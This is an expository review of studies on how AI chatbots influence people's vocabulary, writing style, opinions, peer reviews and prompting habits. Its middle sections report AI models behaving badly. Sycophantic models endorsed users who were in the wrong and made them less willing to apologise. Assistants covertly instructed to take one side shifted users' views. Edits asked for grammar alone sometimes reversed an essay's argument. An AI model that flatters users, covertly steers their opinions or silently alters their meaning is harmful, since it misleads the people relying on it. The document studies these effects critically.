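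Random assignment rules out a composition effect. Reinforcement is also unlikely, because the game told players whether they had picked the right image but did not reward them for using the chatbot's words in their descriptions. They seem to have imitated the chatbot without intending to.

The experiment shows the effect only over minutes, not months. The podcast results suggest a longer-lasting effect, but they come from different people and words. The experiment's participants already knew both "cup" and "mug" and had little reason to prefer either. They also encountered each of the chatbot's words in four of the 12 rounds, far more concentrated exposure than most people get to "meticulous". To connect the two results, researchers could ask participants to describe more images a month later.

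### Where the favored words came from

ChatGPT learned English from people but used "delve" much more than they did. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, investigated several possible reasons. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had spiked in biomedical abstracts without an obvious cause. These words were much rarer in research abstracts, Wikipedia and news text than in ChatGPT's output, so the model was probably not just copying its training data. Samples of different national varieties of English did not support the popular theory that "delve" came from the English of Nigeria, where some of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers may have lived.

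Juzek and Ward then compared two versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta that anyone can download. Both have the same architecture, but only one went through RLHF and related fine-tuning. The version without this training predicted human-written and ChatGPT-written abstracts about equally well, while the fine-tuned version predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better. This suggests that ChatGPT's word choices come from the later stages of training, although the difference could reflect some other feature of its style.

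In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had a newer pair of Llama models continue 9,853 abstracts. Meta had trained one of the two on human preferences, using a method related to RLHF that does not use reinforcement learning. That model used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the other.

The two researchers also recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, and showed them pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair had more of the words that the preference-trained model overused, and participants chose it 52.4% of the time. A preference this slight is easy to miss in a single comparison, but training on thousands of comparisons could make a model overuse those words.

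This is moderate evidence that human ratings created the vocabulary. Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their participants' choices, so they could not test whether such a small preference produces such a large change. They left abstracts containing "delve" and other notorious words out of the test, and they had to exclude almost half the ratings because of poor quality. "Nuanced" had increased more than any other word, yet participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". This may be because they had already learned to associate the word with AI.

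OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the developer could inspect the training itself. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI traced them to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

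Mentions of goblins then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only with that setting. This may be partly because developers reuse a model's own answers as training examples, which reinforces the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

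This case shows that a training reward can make a model overuse a word, which makes the RLHF explanation for "delve" more plausible. It does not show that human raters like goblins, because the reward was for a personality. A developer can look for such habits before release by comparing a model's word frequencies before and after preference training, as Juzek and Ward did. If a word has become much more common, the developer can check whether the reward gives higher scores to text that contains it.

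### AI-written text and changed writers

Chatbot vocabulary has spread across the web, but AI may have written much of the text that contains it, and that text can't show whether people changed the words they use. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages archived since 2021. In July 2026, it flagged 10% of pages as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35%.

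The 35% figure is less certain than the 10% figure because only 10–15% of pages have a date the researchers could read, and these are not a random sample, according to the methodology from Pew Research Center, which published the study. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, most of which must be errors. Such errors matter little for commercial sites, where it flagged about 9% of pages in early 2026, but the 1% it flagged on university and government sites may all be errors.

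Bestvater and colleagues also counted words such as "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry" on pages published after ChatGPT's release. These rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. The increase could have happened without any person changing how they write. Suppose AI wrote 35% of the pages in 2026 and human writers still used these words 12 times per 10,000. The AI pages would then need a rate of

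(26 − 0.65 × 12) / 0.35 = 52 per 10,000 words,

a little over four times the human rate. Given how heavily some GPT models favor these words, that is quite possible. So the figures are compatible with a large change in human writing or none at all. Most of the increase had also happened by early 2024, when the detector flagged under 4% of commercial pages, and the rate has barely moved since. Em dashes, by contrast, became common only from 2025. A list of AI words is a poor gauge of how much AI text there is, because the models' habits keep changing.

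Evidence that writing is becoming more uniform needs similar care. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is an early version of a study that Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026. The published version covers more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles and academic papers. According to its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, having a language model polish or rewrite texts kept their core content but cut the variance in their complexity by 21–50%. The standard deviation, a measure of the spread between plain and elaborate writing, therefore fell by about 11–29%.

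Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that variability in published writing also dropped sharply when ChatGPT came out, and that heavier use of language models was associated with further change. Scimex describes this as a loss of complexity. But Sourati says in Medzerian's *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (2026) that the range of styles shrank without writing getting simpler. Creative writing on Reddit lost the most variety, followed by academic abstracts. News lost less, perhaps because newsrooms already enforce a house style.

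Rewriting also removed some of what a text reveals about its author. Computer models that guess traits such as age, politics and personality from writing were about 6% less accurate on the rewritten texts, which consistently read as if their authors were older, more often male, more liberal and less empathic. An assessor who studies users through their AI-polished text will therefore get a distorted picture, and could mistake the distortion for a change in the users themselves.

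Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who don't use language models are starting to write like them. The podcast evidence makes this plausible, but the rewriting test cannot show it because the AI made the edits. The trend in published text cannot show it either, because the text comes from both people who use AI and people who don't. A better test would compare essays that students wrote by hand in supervised exams before and after 2022.

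### Dropping "delve"

By the spring of 2024, researchers were posting on social media about "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT. In the podcasts, the gap between "delve" and its control peaked around the middle of that year and then closed. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word so they wouldn't sound like a chatbot. If so, both the rise and the decline are adaptation, since people changed their behavior in response to an AI system. An assessor who compared only 2022 with 2026 could find "delve" near its old level and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had never affected its use.

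However, the chatbot had also changed. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. GPT-4o, which replaced it for free users in May 2024, multiplied them by about 40, and GPT-5 lowered them to 0.7 of the human level. Speakers may have stopped saying "delve" simply because they saw it less.

Two details suggest that avoidance is at least part of the explanation. People began saying "delve" less while GPT-4o was still heavily overusing it. And GPT-5 dropped both "delve" and most of the other words that earlier ChatGPT models overused, yet "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed common in podcasts. Both details fit the idea that people avoid the words they know are seen as signs of AI and keep the rest. The evidence is not conclusive, because some words may become habits more easily than others. A more direct test would be to ask podcast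 hosts which words they associate with AI and check whether those are the words they dropped.

Writers have reacted in different ways. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, followed 2,100 people who posted on the chat platform Discord before and after ChatGPT's release. They scored each person's writing by how much better a modern language model predicted it than an older model trained only on pre-2022 text. After the release, 18% of the people moved toward AI style, and 21% moved away from it or kept their earlier complexity. Another 41% kept a fairly stable style but wrote more about AI, and the rest fit no group.

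Average use of the words studied rose 23% on Discord in early 2023, then fell 18% from its peak, leaving it about 1% above where it began (1.23 × 0.82 = 1.01). Computer science papers followed a similar path. Doshi and Li interpret the fall as people avoiding a style that had become embarrassing. But the fall began in late 2023, several months before the posts about "delve", so that word's reputation is unlikely to have caused the decline.

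Doshi and Li followed the same authors over time, which is an advantage over the podcast study. But they studied written text, so they cannot be sure that the authors who moved toward AI style wrote their own messages. They call the 21% who moved away from it or kept their earlier complexity "Resistors", but they never asked them about their motives, and some may have given AI no thought. People's style also drifts for reasons unrelated to AI. Measuring how far the same authors drifted between 2021 and 2022 would show how much of the later divergence needs explaining.

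## Checking whether AI writing help changes what people argue

AI writing assistants supply arguments as well as words, so a person who accepts their suggestions may make a case they would not have made alone. The writer may also come to believe it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested for both effects in an experiment with 1,506 people in the US, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023).

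Participants replied to a mock Reddit post that asked whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. Everyone else saw suggested text whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word or keep typing. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released before ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the model generate text in favor of social media for one group and against it for the other.

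People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted 11.5% whole from the assistant, so most did not simply paste in its sentences. Haste explains part of the effect. People who spent four to six minutes writing moved about half as far toward the assistant's side as those who finished in under 160 seconds.

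In a survey after the task, 45% of the people whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistant that criticized social media shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction, about 0.2 standard deviations. Some writers therefore seem to have changed their minds, at least briefly, though some may have answered to match what they had just written. The researchers did not survey them again later. They also didn't ask for opinions beforehand, in case stating a view made people stick to it. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but without earlier answers we can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

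*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), a follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Biased suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, so taking part in the writing seems to matter.

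A human co-writer might have the same effect as an AI assistant. Jakesch and colleagues suspect a difference, because earlier research found that human co-writers change each other's opinions gradually, whereas their AI assistant affected people's writing from the first sentence. But their experiment did not include a human assistant.

### How writers come to react instead of forming their own points

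Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how people write with such an assistant. They gave 19 people the same task and interviewed each one immediately afterwards, replaying the session and asking what the person had been thinking at each suggestion. They also analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, using language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics.

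The interviewees usually began with ideas of their own, such as friends they had made online. When they paused to plan a sentence, a suggestion appeared within a second or two. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." They now had to decide whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than working out a point of their own. Many accepted a suggestion as long as it didn't contradict what they meant to say. They then reworded it or added a personal experience, but usually kept the assistant's point.

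Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. Even suggestions that participants rejected could determine what they wrote about. One participant disliked the assistant's positive suggestions about social media and wrote rebuttals to them.

The interviewees felt in control because they could refuse or edit any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. Suppose a writer believes five good things and five bad things about social media. An assistant that suggests only the bad ones can fill her essay with them, and she will agree with every sentence. One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

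Bhat and colleagues think opinions may change as a result, because people are more persuaded by arguments they have elaborated on themselves. A few interviewees said their views had shifted. However, the researchers did not measure attitudes, so their account plausibly explains the 2023 survey results but does not separately show that opinions change.

The logs are consistent with the interviews. Participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent time reading suggestions. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about that topic in the essay, including about 2 that the participant wrote unaided.

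Cause and effect could be reversed in that last link. The assistant continued whatever a person was writing, so someone already writing about addiction would have received more suggestions about it. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

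Few human colleagues offer a finished sentence at every pause, but one who did would probably be just as distracting. Bhat and colleagues therefore recommend changing the interface. An assistant could complete a sentence at the cursor when the writer's direction is clear, and use a sidebar for ideas that might change the topic or stance. The researchers have not tested whether this would reduce the effect on opinions.

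### Changes of meaning in AI-written and AI-edited text

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to a group that could use a chatbot however they liked, and the other 45 to write without one. Of the 55, 28 used the chatbot lightly or not at all, and 27 had it write much of their essay.

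The heavy users' essays were 69% more likely than the control group's to stay neutral on the question about money and happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues take this to mean that the essays don't convey the users' actual opinions. But they did not measure those opinions separately, and the heavy users had chosen to rely on the chatbot. People with no firm view on the question may be more willing to let a chatbot write their essay.

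Comparing all 55 people with the 45 in the control group would avoid this problem. If the light users were no more neutral than the control group, the increase across all 55 would be about 34% (69% × 27/55). With so few people, an effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they reported similar satisfaction. A sample this small could miss a moderate difference in satisfaction. People paid $8 for an essay on a set question may also care less about their voice than they would in a letter to a friend.

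Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI editing with people's own revisions, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They converted every version into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models moved them farther and mostly in the same direction.

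In general revisions, the models used 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones, while the students typically changed their emotional language by less than 5%. The models also made the essays more formal and analytical, and cut pronouns by 40–60% as personal stories disappeared. Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion in the essays about happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that RLHF may favor whatever most people find convincing, including both emotional and logical appeals, but they did not test this.

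Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the comparison.

The researchers give examples of such changes but no count. On average, grammar edits changed essays much less than the rewriting did. When asked to fix the grammar, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini moved essays only about a fifth as far as it did when given what the researchers call a minimal instruction, which told it to rewrite the essay at a similar length. That instruction is therefore a poor test of light editing. The human comparison also favors humans, because the students were revising their own work and knew what they meant. A hired editor might have changed more.

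In political writing, by contrast, AI help made people seem more extreme and more confident. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to state their opinions on political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. A chatbot then used one of these to write a new paragraph, which the person could edit. Readers who did not know that AI was involved rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points higher for extremity and 7.8 points higher for confidence, on scales from 0 to 100.

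The two results may be compatible. The chatbots in Röttger and colleagues' study always started from the writer's stated opinion, while the heavy users in the happiness study could ask for an essay without stating an opinion. A chatbot might strengthen an opinion it is given and stay neutral when it is given none. Testing this would require asking the same chatbot the same question with and without the user's opinion.

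Writers did little to correct the exaggeration. They edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time, although they generally disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. Warnings made no reliable difference in a second experiment with 669 writers. In a third, the researchers generated several drafts and picked the one they predicted would stay closest to the writer's own position. This cut the added extremeness by about 55%, but writers then preferred the AI's version 49% of the time, down from 59%.

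These comparisons show that the text changed, but they don't show that the writer's beliefs did. In another of the experiments, 7,996 readers rated their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 immediately before and after reading. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points farther toward the position argued for than paragraphs people had written alone. This advantage appeared only for paragraphs in which AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. Because readers weren't asked again later, it is unknown how long the extra persuasion lasted.

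### Criteria in peer review

Abdulhai and colleagues studied writing by professionals, who might check AI-written text more carefully. They examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, where a detector had flagged 21% of reviews as AI-generated. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as fully human and one classed as fully AI-written, so that they could compare the two kinds of review on the same work. They then used a language model to pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review.

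| Point raised in the review | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Novelty as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Reproducibility as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Limited generalization as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Poor scalability as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

The AI reviews focused less on clarity and more on whether a paper's methods would work elsewhere or on a larger scale. Their scores were also slightly higher, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The study's abstract reports a gap of a full point, but its results show 0.3. Some of the large relative differences are small in absolute terms. Praise for reproducibility was 136% more common in the AI reviews, but that means it appeared in 4% of reviews instead of 2%.

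The reviewers' own standards may not have changed. A reviewer who has a chatbot write the whole review may still value clear writing just as much but not apply that standard. The reviewers who use chatbots may also be the ones in a hurry, who might have skipped comments on clarity anyway. Comparing the same people's reviews from before and after they started using AI would help separate these explanations, but Abdulhai and colleagues had data from only one year.

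Authors receive the review even if the reviewer privately disagrees with it. If a fifth of reviews put less weight on clarity and more on scalability, authors have a reason to run larger experiments and spend less time on their prose. An assessor could check whether they are doing so by comparing their papers before and after they received AI-written reviews.

### Flattering replies and the willingness to apologize

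Chatbots also comment on what people have done, and their approval can act as a reward. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how this approval affects people in a conflict. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. Eleven leading models endorsed the poster's actions in an average of 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

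Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in which people received either approving or disapproving replies. Afterwards, participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after approving replies than after disapproving ones.

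| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to be from a person or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict from the participant's past, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, but these results matter most because participants were judging their own behavior. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

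Because there was no neutral group, these differences combine the effect of approval with that of criticism. Critical replies may have caused part of the gap by making people more willing to apologize than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured intentions right after the conversation, so it is unknown whether anyone later apologized or how long the effect lasted.

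The second experiment is the most direct test here of whether a human adviser would have the same effect. Everyone read AI-generated replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. People trusted the supposed human more, but approval affected their judgment about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. The same flattery from a friend might do similar harm, though a friend may also know the other person and bring up their side later. The larger difference is probably that people get approval more often from chatbots, which approve more readily than people do and are available all day.

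Participants rated the approving replies as better, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. The learning rule predicts this if approval is a reward, but one conversation is not enough to tell whether people return more often. The approving replies also mentioned the other person's perspective less, so participants may have been less willing to apologize because the advice was one-sided, rather than because they enjoyed the approval.

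A study lasting several months could record whether people consult a chatbot more often after it approves of them, and how they handle conflicts they never discussed with it. If they became less willing to apologize in those conflicts too, the chatbot would have changed more than their opinion of a single argument.

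## Checking whether people change how they prompt

People who shared their ChatGPT conversations in 2025 wrote less politely than those who did so in 2023, used more sentence fragments, and more often left the chatbot to work out what they wanted. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) suggest that users have learned how much a chatbot can infer. But Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individual users' habits barely changed.

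### What changed in shared prompts

Šekrst and Karlić took 1,000 English prompts per year from conversations that users had made public through ChatGPT's share function. Language models labeled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. The last two rows of the table cover only requests for a task, such as a translation, not questions that ask for information.

| Feature of the prompt | 2023 | 2025 |
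|---|---|---|
| Polite or social wording, such as "please" or "hello" | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Request put as a question, such as "Can you translate this?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Sentence fragment, or pasted text with no instruction | 8.2% | 16.7% |
| Names the action (all task requests) | 62.9% | 48.0% |
| Names the action (first prompt of a conversation only) | 67.6% | 55.4% |

The largest change, 14.9 percentage points, is in how often prompts name the requested action. "Translate the text below" names it, while "here is the song" depends on an earlier request for a translation. The declines in politeness and in questions partly overlap because the researchers counted "could you" and "would you" as polite wording.

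Longer conversations could also have made prompts less explicit, since someone who has already explained a task can simply write "try again". Follow-up prompts grew from 55% to 63% of task requests. If that share had stayed at its 2023 level, the proportion of 2025 prompts naming the action would have been

0.448 × 55.4% + 0.552 × 43.6% = 48.9%,

where 43.6% is the figure for follow-up prompts in 2025. The actual figure was 48.0%, so longer conversations explain only about 1 of the 14.9 points. First prompts alone show a fall of 12.2 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

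Reinforcement could produce this trend. If a fragment brings as good an answer as a full sentence, the user gets the same reward for less typing. But ChatGPT's user base grew substantially in those two years, and Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that they cannot separate such learning from a change in who was using it.

Their own data show how much the mix of users could matter. In a preliminary sample from Reddit communities where people discuss prompting techniques, the same measures moved in the opposite direction. Technical users often write long, explicit instructions. If they made up a smaller share of ChatGPT users in 2025 than in 2023, the average prompt would have become less explicit even if nobody had changed how they wrote.

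### The same Copilot users over six months

Hicke and Tomlinson could follow individuals because they had access to Microsoft's records. To study mostly new users, they excluded everyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024. They followed 11,905 people from April through September. Most people use a chatbot on only a few days, so the researchers sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, from 1 up to 50 or more. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last.

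Individual Copilot users' messages became 6–10% more complex, as measured by average sentence length. The share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by 0–2%. The number of different tasks and subjects they brought to Copilot fell by roughly 10–30%.

To measure the overall trend, Hicke and Tomlinson took a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day from all the new users. The changes in this population were about three times as large as those within individuals, and some were in the opposite direction. For example, the average number of messages a user sent per conversation grew by about half across the population, but it fell over time among people with 11 to 25 active days.

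New users were the main cause of the population trend. The researchers took people who used Copilot on only one to four days and grouped them by when they first appeared. Those who arrived later already wrote in the way the population was moving toward. This is a composition effect, as in the earlier example of newcomers who write longer prompts.

The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and did more professional work with Copilot, but most of this difference was already present in their earliest conversations. An assessor who compared the two groups at a single point in time could easily mistake these early differences for improvement in prompting through practice.

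Task completion is the least reliable of these measures. When two human annotators judged whether users had completed their tasks, they agreed on only 62% of the conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson treat the measure as a sign of how concrete the task was. The averages could also hide change if some users' sentences got longer while others' got shorter.

Some people who were new to Copilot may have already formed their prompting habits on ChatGPT, which had been available for 16 months when the study period began. The study would then have missed the time when their prompting changed most.

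### How early phrasing settles

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied such early habits in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for sharing their chats. They took the opening prompts of about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024, and split each prompt into what the user wanted and how they asked for it. In "Please write a Python program", the user wants a Python program and asks for it with "Please" and an instruction.

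For the 2,032 most persistent users, these curves fit the number of different phrasings and requests after n conversations:

phrasings ≈ ln(n + 0.77) + 0.45

requests ≈ 0.65n + 0.90

After 5 conversations, the average user had tried about 2 phrasings and 4 kinds of request. After 20, they had tried 3 or 4 phrasings and about 14 kinds of request. People kept bringing new tasks but asked for them in much the same few ways. Users did not converge on a common style, so there is no sign that experience leads everyone to one best way of prompting.

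Users tended to keep using wording from their first five conversations. People who wrote "please" in at least one of those five used it in 29% of their later conversations, compared with 2.5% for everyone else, a ratio of 11.5. Across 13 words and phrases, this ratio ranged from about 6 for "I" to 49 for "hi".

Zhu and colleagues interpret this as early prompts influencing later ones, but a simpler explanation is that polite people are polite both early and late. The researchers tried to rule this out with a model that gives each user a separate baseline. However, whether someone wrote "please" in their first five conversations is also a fixed fact about that person, so the model cannot separate a habit that the early prompts created from one the person already had. The result is still good evidence that phrasing is stable.

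People who varied their phrasing more in their first few conversations kept using the service longer, so long-term users may vary their phrasing more than newcomers even if nobody has learned to do so.

### Why WildChat is a poor guide to typical users

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat but warned that its users are unusual. The service ran on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and even its occasional users resembled heavy Copilot users. Among people active on 10 days or fewer, programming and creative writing made up 36% of conversations on WildChat but less than 9% on Copilot.

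WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address. One person with a phone and a laptop may appear as two users, and several people in an office may appear as one. Some prompts are near-identical templates, which suggests that programs sent them. A program that sends the same template 100 times would look like a person with a very strong habit. Most of these prompts came after the period Zhu and colleagues studied, and the stable habits in the Copilot data do not depend on them.

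The two datasets also differ on whether people explore. Copilot users narrowed their range of tasks, while light and moderate WildChat users widened theirs. A developer who relied on WildChat to design a product for typical users could therefore misjudge whether those users need encouragement to try new things.

### When a better model changes how people prompt

People can change how they prompt when they switch to a new model. Zhu and colleagues found 246 WildChat users who had several conversations with GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available. Their phrasing had varied little in their last few conversations with GPT-3.5. Their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from those last GPT-3.5 prompts about as much as a new user's early prompts differ from one another.

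However, these users chose when to switch, and may have switched because they had a new kind of task in mind. The comparison also covers a longer period than the one within GPT-3.5, which could by itself make the prompts look more different. Making the same comparison around an arbitrary date for people who stayed with GPT-3.5 would show how much difference to expect without a switch.

An experiment avoids both problems. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing at least 10 prompts for an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3. One version of DALL-E 3 used people's prompts largely as written. People with this version wrote prompts 24% longer on average than those of the DALL-E 2 group, and the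 gap widened over successive attempts. Participants weren't told which model they had, so they could only have been responding to the images they got.

To find out how much this adaptation helped, Jahani and colleagues also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. They measured how closely each image matched the target and split the total gain in two:

gain from the model = old prompts on the new model − old prompts on the old model = 0.0084

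gain from prompting = new prompts on the new model − old prompts on the new model = 0.0079

The scores measure similarity, with 1 being a perfect match. The total gain was about 0.19 standard deviations, and nearly half of it came from people changing their prompts. Running the longer prompts on DALL-E 2 did not clearly help, so the extra detail was useful only with a model that could use it.

The third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which a language model silently rewrote their prompts. The rewriting cut the advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%, because it often added details people hadn't asked for or changed their meaning. Developers who use automatic rewriting to spare users from adapting should therefore check that it preserves what users asked for.

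People in the image task adapted within a session of about 22 minutes, whereas Copilot users changed little in six months. The image task had a visible target, immediate feedback and a bonus for the closest matches. A chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost any prompt, and Zhu and colleagues point out that users may therefore never find out that a different prompt would have worked better. Under the learning rule, someone who gets the answer they expected has no prediction error, so they learn nothing.

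Whether a better model leads people to write longer or shorter prompts also depends on the task. Recreating an exact picture rewards detail, so people wrote longer prompts with the better model. If the task is to translate a paragraph, a better model may understand "to English" without further instructions. The experiment shows that people can adapt quickly, but not how long the new habits last or whether the same thing happens with text.

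### Who adjusts to whom within a conversation

ChatGPT's models adjust their wording to users more than users adjust to them. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat conversations in eight languages, using the formula

convergence = P(word in reply, given that it was in the previous message) − P(word in reply)

Suppose a user writes negative words such as "not" in 30% of messages overall, but in 38% of messages that follow a chatbot answer containing one. The user's convergence on negative words is then 0.08.

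In English, average convergence on function words, such as pronouns and articles, was 0.068 for the models and 0.035 for users. On common nouns it was 0.442 for the models and 0.141 for users. Models also converged more than users in the other seven languages. The models' noun figure is high partly because a chatbot asked about a car has to mention the car to answer.

Users adjusted to ChatGPT about as much as people adjust to each other. In everyday dialogues and technical support chats between people, convergence ranged from 0.020 to 0.036 on function words and from 0.103 to 0.132 on nouns. Neither users nor ChatGPT consistently adjusted more as a conversation went on. The model is responding to text in the current conversation and nobody has retrained it, so this is not co-adaptation in the sense that matters for training.

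A randomized experiment also found little general imitation. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (*Mind the Style*, 2026) assigned 312 people a friendly or a businesslike chatbot to help them find an embassy on a map. The friendly chatbot wrote longer and more positive messages, but its users didn't write longer messages than the other group, and their style was no closer to the friendly chatbot's than to the businesslike one's.

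Some narrower features did correlate, such as how often the user and the chatbot mentioned numbers, possibly because they were discussing the same directions. In Yakura and colleagues' image game, people picked up individual words from a chatbot. A chatbot may therefore influence which word people choose for a cup without changing how polite or brief they are.

### How far the conflict can be resolved

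The results conflict partly because the studies used different measures, so neither study directly tests the other's result. Hicke and Tomlinson measured sentence length, while Šekrst and Karlić checked whether a prompt named the action the user wanted and contained polite wording. Someone who pastes in a formal letter without an instruction may raise the average sentence length in the first study and the share of unstated requests in the second.

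The studies also cover different periods. ChatGPT went through several models between 2023 and 2025, and if each new model led users to experiment again, their habits could have changed in steps that a six-month study would miss. Šekrst and Karlić compared different people in each year and saw only conversations that someone wanted to share. If people shared impressive prompts in 2023 and everyday ones in 2025, the shared prompts would have changed more than private ones.

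Private chat histories from the same years are a better source. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues analyzed ChatGPT conversations from January 2023 to October 2025, donated by 300 people. Throughout this period, users addressed ChatGPT somewhat like a person in 20–30% of their turns, using words such as "you" and "please", slang or small talk. The share of ChatGPT's answers with similar language rose from about 30% to 60%, so users did not become more personal as ChatGPT did.

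The steady figure for users is compatible with both a decline in politeness and no change. Polite wording appeared in only 17.5% of the messages with such language, or about 4% of all messages. If it fell by a third, as it did in the shared prompts, the overall figure would drop by only about 1.3 percentage points, which would be hard to see in a figure that varies between 20% and 30%.

Follow-up prompts might also name the action less often because users accept ChatGPT's suggestions more often. In the donated histories, the share of conversations in which users took up at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Someone who answers "yes" to an offer of a summary has requested one without naming the action. More such offers could make prompts shorter even if people start conversations the same way as before. This can't explain the similar change in first prompts, which come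 before any offer.

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how individuals' politeness changes. After allowing for differences between users and for early wording, they estimated how the odds of using each word or phrase changed with every further conversation. Over 14 conversations, the median number for their persistent users, the odds of "please" rose by about 1%, while the odds of "can you" fell by 3% and of an opening "hi" by 8%. In the shared prompts, the odds of polite wording fell by about 37%.

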